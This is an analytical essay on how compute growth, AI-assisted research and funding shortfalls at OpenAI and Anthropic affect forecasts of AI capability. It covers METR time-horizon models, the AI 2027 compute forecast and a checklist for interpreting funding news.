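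Compute would keep growing at that point, but more slowly. Even with level investment, companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and labs could still use the same compute to train better models. Growth would slow because of the size of the economy, not because one lab had difficulty raising money.

### How slower compute growth affects capability

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

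Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

**Y = F(A × C)**

A lab can therefore improve its models with more compute or with algorithms that make better use of it. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

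**rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Because β is positive, each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the growth rate of A soon halves too.

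A slowdown in compute therefore hits progress twice, once through training and once through algorithms. Since time horizons and R&D compute had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple rule:

**growth in time horizon = constant × growth in R&D compute**

Growth is measured here on a logarithmic scale, on which twofold growth is half of fourfold growth. In the earlier example, a fall in compute growth from 4.2 to 2.1 times a year would cut time-horizon growth to about 52% of its former rate and lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 13.5. Getting from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month requires about 4.4 doublings, which would take 4.9 years instead of 2.6.

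Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute, so the model predicts a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. But most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

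They then applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | About 2 years later |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years later |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown began. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and the ability to do one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

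The dates are now of limited use. OpenAI has since raised its compute plans, though a larger total postpones the slowdown only if spending also keeps growing quickly after 2028. Long time horizons are also becoming harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November.

The rule depends far more on the assumption that compute, not researchers' work, limits the improvement of algorithms. Including human researchers in the model barely changes the result. If their number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result completely, because a lab could multiply their work much faster than it can hire people. Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves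 its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that AI would start to automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Researchers disagree about how far extra work on algorithms can replace experiments. One common formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who used it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and related posts:

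**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45**

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, quadrupling compute alone makes it 1.9 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. If a lab has a fixed number of chips, each additional researcher speeds up progress by less than the one before, but the speed of progress has no ceiling.

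In practice, a lab's supply of chips might limit how much it gains from more ideas. If a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and its researchers already have 100 good ideas, another thousand ideas help only if some of them are better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, accepts that this is one of the strongest objections to runaway software progress but finds a good chance that the objection fails. Better researchers can choose more promising experiments, run them on small models and stop the failures early. A thousand extra ideas would then improve the 100 experiments the lab has enough chips to run.

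However, small experiments may miss the most important improvements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. A lab can't learn the full value of such a change without paying for a large run. Better training data may also account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, and estimates of that progress could be off by almost a factor of ten.

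Software improvements can replace training compute but still depend on experiments, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for the last stage of training, which teaches a model to reason, let OpenAI match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the first-stage compute. By Epoch AI's illustrative figures, a run that cost about $200 million would now cost about $22 million.

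OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a larger model. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because that would have required more experiments, data and time than it had while rivals were catching up. Spending less on the final run therefore didn't reduce OpenAI's need for capital, and a larger share of the money went to experiments.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on AI's contribution. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

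METR mainly relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

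METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI also learns well-specified tasks most easily, so it may speed up messier work less.

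Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's estimate of the speed-up but disputes its guess that AI accounts for 80% of it. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Those chips also speed up progress, and METR attributes their contribution to AI. After separating the effect of the chips from that of AI, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. The Greenblatt formula gives a similar answer. If labour and compute grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

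This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since final training runs use only a small part of a lab's R&D compute. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic expanded its experiments that much. Its total compute expense grew almost fivefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with about fourfold a year since 2023. The extra growth is modest, and part of it went to serving customers and to expensive short-term capacity. Tadepalli has a good argument that compute helped, but the public accounts don't show how much.

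Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, not because of what it has observed. If a lab buys more chips because AI is useful, the two causes are difficult to separate.

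### Whether AI researchers make capital less important

AI systems that do research make a lab less dependent on new capital in one respect, because the lab can keep making progress with the chips it already has. Under the Greenblatt formula, quadrupling a lab's labour produces the same gain as multiplying its R&D compute by 5.4. If the lab's funding stopped, AI labour could make up for some of the progress it had expected from new chips.

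But each extra chip becomes more valuable to a lab that can still raise money. Quadrupling labour makes each extra unit of experimental compute 2.1 times as productive, because researchers have more and better ideas to test. The AI researchers also use some of the lab's R&D compute. Rivals can use AI researchers too, so a lab with less compute may still fall behind even as its own progress speeds up.

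Faster progress can also bring in the capital to continue, since more revenue pays for more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. Anthropic didn't sustain the early-2026 rate. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which is an annualised rate of 4.7 times.

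AI-assisted research seems to be making capital more important, at least for now. METR's failure to find a bottleneck isn't strong evidence against this, because Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. To learn whether AI can sustain the acceleration alone, researchers would need to observe a lab whose AI kept improving while its experimental compute stayed level, and no frontier lab has been in that position recently.

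### The AI 2027 forecast and what happened

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a leading lab that automates AI research during 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects how much money and compute this would take. The lab's spending on compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year and compute per dollar about 1.4-fold, so its total compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Dean modeled the leading lab on OpenAI, so the projections can be compared directly with OpenAI's figures.

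| | Forecast in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16–17 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading lab's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading lab's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion committed by OpenAI |
| Leading lab's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | OpenAI expects $35 billion, and Anthropic had $33 billion in nine months |
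| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million working |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was very close. For 2026, Dean underestimated spending and overestimated OpenAI's revenue, so investors have had to supply more of the money than expected. Anthropic will earn about $50 billion in 2026 if its fourth quarter matches its third, which is more than Dean forecast for the leading lab. For 2027, Dean projected $100 billion of compute costs and $140 billion of revenue, while OpenAI now expects revenue of about $105 billion.

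Dean also expected a few labs to take a growing share of the world's compute, and this has happened faster than forecast. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 5% at the end of 2024 and forecast that it would have about 9% during late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

AI research has sped up sooner than the scenario projected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's finding as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Higher spending may have contributed, but the comparison can't show how much, because the scenario's estimates of AI's effect on research were far more speculative than its budgets.

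The supplement was least accurate about how labs use their compute. It assigned 40% of the leading lab's compute in 2024 to training runs and only 4% to research experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs for released models took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, although Dean's category also included unreleased attempts. Dean expected experiments to reach 35% by the end of 2027, when there would be many AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

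## What happens to development and forecasts when funding changes

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion, and by early December it had received $11 billion. The missing $19 billion would last about five months at its expected cash burn of $45 billion a year. But OpenAI held more than $100 billion at the end of September, so it can spend as planned through 2027 without that money. The shortfall should barely change forecasts of its progress in 2027, but it should affect forecasts for 2028 onwards somewhat more.

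### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI first sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). In October it lowered this to $1.25 trillion and then cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

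The $11 billion counts as capital received because investors wired it on 6 November. Up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) names SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed fund from the United Arab Emirates, among the investors. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in that region. Dina reports that the round was still open at the start of December and that OpenAI had given investors more time.

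Falling share prices explain only part of the weak demand for OpenAI's round. Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in November, although its valuation was $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected. Faisal reports that, according to one financial adviser, no wealthy clients had shown interest in OpenAI's round. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter.

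The weak round probably didn't delay OpenAI's listing, which the company now plans for the first half of 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, links the delay to Anthropic's listing. But Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, reports that OpenAI had already put off its own listing in August, before the round ran into trouble.

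### How large the shortfall is

The size of the shock depends on what a forecaster had assumed.

| Assumed before the news | Difference after $11 billion arrived | Months of burn at $45 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion, as first sought | −$19 billion | −5.1 |
| $20 billion, the revised target | −$9 billion | −2.4 |
| Nothing | +$11 billion | +2.9 |

If investors provide the other $9 billion, the shortfall against the first target shrinks to $10 billion, or less than three months of burn.

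The earlier estimate of OpenAI's runway excluded the round. With the $11 billion, OpenAI would have about $53 billion at the end of 2027, enough to last until about October 2028 at the $64 billion a year its forecasts imply for 2028 to 2030. With the full $30 billion, its money would have lasted until about February 2029. The missing $19 billion shortens the runway by less than four months because OpenAI expects to be spending faster by then.

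A funding shortfall could affect research before the money runs out, because OpenAI has to order much of its 2028 compute during 2027. It would start 2028 with $53 billion, which is less than a year's burn, instead of the $72 billion the full round would have left it. To keep a year's burn in reserve, it must raise more money or trim its orders in 2027.

Other changes matter at least as much. A long delay to the listing could hold back Amazon's last $35 billion, which is more than the round lost. 财联社's *OpenAI“烧钱”猛如虎：今年现金消耗料达450亿美元 明年营收有望增两倍* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also raised its forecast of 2026 revenue by about $5 billion, or 16%, to $35 billion. The forecast burn rose by $20 billion, so expected spending for the year increased by about $25 billion. An 18% shortfall from the $105 billion revenue forecast for 2027 would alone cost OpenAI $19 billion.

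The round matters more as evidence about future fundraising, because investors have hesitated over $20 billion and OpenAI would need much more than that by the end of 2030. In July, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Its cash at the start of 2026, the spring round (including Amazon's last payment) and the $11 billion add up to about $173 billion, so it would have to find about another $105 billion.

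### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI was still planning to expand when the round ran into trouble. Its latest revenue and cash-burn forecasts imply it will spend about $145 billion in 2027, up from $80 billion in 2026. In November it signed the contract described earlier for six years of AMD-based capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes startups that are quietly trying to offload servers. OpenAI, by contrast, was in talks to install its own Jalapeño chips in an SB Energy data centre.

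These plans are weak evidence of what OpenAI will do if it doesn't get the money. A company seeking investors has reason to present an ambitious plan, and this one assumes that revenue will triple. The $856 billion compute plan that Stan reports also dates from July, before investors pulled back.

If a lab did cut back its spending, the first evidence would probably appear in other companies' figures. Microsoft and Amazon report their backlogs of signed contracts every quarter, and a large renegotiation could reduce them. A delayed data centre is harder to interpret, since builders also miss deadlines when the customer has plenty of money. Tighter limits for free users could result from a shortage of either cash or chips.

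### How a lab can respond

A lab will usually try the measures that are quickest and easiest to reverse before any that would damage its products or research. The table applies this order to OpenAI's $19 billion shortfall.

| Response | What it could provide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw on the reserve | The full $19 billion, from more than $100 billion | A shorter runway |
| Borrow | $4.7 billion from a credit line unused in March, and more from debt markets | Interest |
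| Raise prices | $19 billion, if each paying subscriber paid about $190 more a year | Lost customers |
| Cut products | Part of the cost of free use, about $4 billion for inference in 2025 | Fewer future customers |
| Renegotiate contracts | Depends on terms that OpenAI hasn't published | Less compute later |
| Cut research | Part of a training budget of about $32 billion in 2026 | Weaker future models |

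There is good evidence that companies draw on their reserves first when funding falls. Brown and Petersen's study of the boom and bust around 2000 found that young companies used cash to protect their R&D when share sales collapsed. OpenAI also plans to use debt markets to fund its growth, according to Dina, although it has no credit rating. Borrowing $19 billion would cost it $1.7 billion a year at the 9% interest rate on Broadcom's loans to Anthropic, or $2.9 billion at the 15% yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

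The rest of the order is less certain. Raising prices looks difficult while competitors are cutting theirs. Anthropic's prices fell by 49% between late August and late November, according to Parekh. OpenAI might therefore cut products or renegotiate contracts first. A lab can also save money by letting contracts expire, which requires no negotiation.

Research may lose chips earlier than its place in the table suggests. If a lab can't cancel its contract for chips, stopping an experiment saves almost no cash. But moving those chips to inference brings in revenue immediately if customers are waiting for capacity. A lab could do this without announcing a cut, and outsiders might notice only when its next model was late.

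A large reserve removes the immediate pressure to make that trade. A lab with $10 billion that loses $19 billion of expected funding must act within months. OpenAI's reserve lets it wait for a better market, a listing or higher revenue, but if none of these arrives, it will have to cut more later.

### From a smaller budget to a later model

A forecaster can convert a cut in compute into a delay by asking how long the lab's normal growth would take to make it up:

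**delay in years = log(planned compute ÷ revised compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)**

Suppose OpenAI cut the full $19 billion from research in 2027. In early 2026, it forecast spending about $65 billion on training in 2027, so the cut would leave $46 billion. If its spending doubles each year and compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4, its compute grows by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, the cut would put it about four months behind.

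If OpenAI instead spread the $19 billion across its $856 billion compute plan, it would lose about 2% of its compute and fall about eight days behind. The eight-day and four-month estimates both assume that capability follows R&D compute, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The four-month estimate is close to a worst case, because OpenAI has raised its compute plans since the $65 billion forecast and could make up some of the delay later.

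OpenAI has more than $100 billion in reserve and may not cut anything, so forecasters need to weight the delay by its probability. Suppose the news raises the chance of a forced cut in 2028 from 20% to 30%, and a cut would delay OpenAI's models by six months. The expected delay then rises by 10% of six months, or about 18 days. These probabilities are invented, but the method keeps forecasters from adding the full six months in response to a worrying headline.

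### One lab's shortage and a shortage for everyone

If OpenAI gave up a gigawatt of working capacity, Anthropic, which has struggled to find enough compute, could rent the chips. OpenAI's models would arrive later, but the date when the first lab reaches a given capability might hardly change. The handover would waste some computing time, and Anthropic might need to rewrite some software for different hardware.

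The same thing happens when a lab gives up chips for reasons other than a lack of money. Anthropic had about $250 billion after its listing, but according to Parekh, it won't renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older Nvidia H200 chips. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below the market rate. At that price they would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, or 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX annually once all its capacity arrives.

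A fall in funding across the industry is more serious, because companies order fewer new chips and data centres and no one else makes up the shortfall. Some early signs of this appeared in autumn 2026. By 30 October the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record close of 6 October, and Alphabet's shares had fallen 12% in a day after its results. Several large technology companies reported or forecast capital spending below analysts' estimates, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

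Spending can fall short of analysts' forecasts and still be higher than last year. A fall in a company's share price doesn't reduce its cash, though it makes selling new shares a more expensive way to raise money. OpenAI and Anthropic together received almost $129 billion from investors in November, after the sell-off. Investors had become more selective and were paying lower prices, but they were still funding frontier labs.

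Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips then fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

Tighter funding was only one cause. New US export rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which left more chips for American customers. More expensive finance also reduced demand, as did a shortage of finished data centres, because companies have little use for even cheap servers without powered buildings to put them in.

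Frontier labs may have gained little from the lower prices. SpaceX cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Elon Musk says prices for the large clusters used in training are still rising, though he has an interest in saying so. Parekh says rents for B200 chips, a Blackwell model, were still 48% higher than in late August, even after the autumn decline.

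If rents on large clusters do fall, the savings will partly offset a loss of funding. A lab that pays 35% less per chip gets 54% more compute for each dollar, so it could lose about a third of its compute budget and still rent the same amount. However, a lab with a long contract at the old price gets no benefit until it renews.

Cheap chips in 2027 can also lead to a shortage later. Cloud companies that earn less from renting out chips will order fewer of them and find it harder to borrow. In June the bank JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A cut in those orders would be much stronger evidence of slower AI progress than one lab's difficult funding round.

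### Would a collapse in investment lengthen timelines?

The argument that a funding collapse would slow AI development rests on how quickly the world's compute has been growing. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the past year, so about 62% of it is less than a year old. If a collapse meant that the next year added only half as much capacity as the past year, capacity would grow by 31% instead of 160%. Measured logarithmically, growth would fall to 28% of its former rate. If growth in labs' R&D compute slowed by the same proportion, then under the Whitfill model the time horizon of AI systems would double about every 25 months instead of every seven.

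Labs with large fixed contracts might also fail, and some of their research teams would break up. On this view, spending more on researchers can't replace the lost chips for long, because each new idea has to wait for an experiment.

The opposing argument is that a collapse would leave the existing chips in place and make them cheaper to use. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If a lab with that split lost half of its customer demand, it could increase R&D compute by half using the spare chips, as long as it could still pay for them. Well-funded labs could also take over capacity from bankrupt competitors.

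AI systems that do research strengthen this argument. If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic can continue without more compute, a lab might keep its pace with the chips it already has. A downturn might also push researchers away from products and towards riskier ideas that need smaller experiments. Investment in AI has mostly paid for larger models and more customers, so fundamental research might shrink less than total spending does.

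The case for longer timelines is stronger if the funding collapse lasts. A lab can pay for idle chips only while it has cash, and its AI researchers need chips too. Anthropic's acceleration doesn't show whether AI could keep speeding up development through a long collapse, because the company's compute was growing quickly at the time. In a slump of a year or two, the leading labs' reserves and the data centres already under construction would probably limit the delay to months. A longer collapse would probably add years, unless AI can keep speeding up its own development without much new hardware.

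How a funding collapse should change a forecast also depends on its cause. If investors leave because interest rates rise, forecasters need to account only for the lost money, but if investors leave because models have stopped improving, the lack of improvement is itself a reason to expect slower progress, even if the money later returns. A forecaster who has already lowered expectations because of disappointing models shouldn't lower them again for the same reason when investors leave.

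### A procedure for funding headlines

Five questions turn a headline into a change in a forecast:

1. Is the money new? Leave out amounts from earlier announcements and shares sold by existing holders.
2. Has the lab received it? Treat promised money separately and weight it by the chance that it arrives.
3. Has the lab already promised it to suppliers? That part pays for compute the forecast may already include.
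4. Can the lab use it this year? Money for a new data centre affects models two or three years later.
5. Is it more or less than the forecast assumed? Only the difference should change the forecast.

The table applies them to a rise and a fall in funding.

| Question | Anthropic's listing | OpenAI's autumn round |
|---|---|---|
| New? | $117.6 billion of the $119.5 billion sold | $11 billion |
| Received? | Yes, by 20 November, less fees | Yes, on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more possible |
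| Already promised? | About $44 billion by 2030 if revenue stays low | Unknown |
| Usable this year? | Only for chips that are already running | The same, and OpenAI already had the cash for those |
| Compared with what was assumed? | About $13 billion more than two days before trading | $19 billion less than first sought |

Anthropic's main offering grew by 155 million shares after its last filing before trading began. At the final price, those shares were worth $13 billion, which would pay for about four months of compute at the company's third-quarter rate. But Anthropic was short of chips before it had this money, so the listing justifies only a small increase in a forecast for 2027. It justifies a larger increase for 2028 and 2029, when new data centres could be running, and makes a forced cut in research less likely in the meantime.

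The same event can be bad news from a different starting point. Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, but it would have raised about $39 billion more if the company had sold the same number of shares at the $2 trillion valuation first expected. A forecaster who had counted on that extra money in September should have lowered the forecast after the listing.

Forecasters who assumed the full $30 billion for OpenAI should subtract $19 billion, mostly from 2028 onwards, and add back any of the remaining $9 billion that arrives. Those who left the round out should add $11 billion. Either way, the direct effect on OpenAI's 2027 models is close to zero.

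The $150 billion cut in OpenAI's valuation target means only that raising $20 billion dilutes existing shareholders by about 1.6% instead of 1.4%. Treating a lower valuation as lost cash is a common error. So is counting one problem twice, for example by subtracting Amazon's $35 billion because the listing is late and then again as a failed investment.

Forecasters also go wrong when they assume one lab's trouble applies to the whole industry. To justify a large cut to an industry-wide forecast, they would need evidence that cloud companies were reducing their annual capital spending, that lenders had stopped financing new sites, or that chip orders for 2027 and 2028 were falling. Lower rental prices for small clusters are a reason to check for those changes, but they don't justify the cut on their own.
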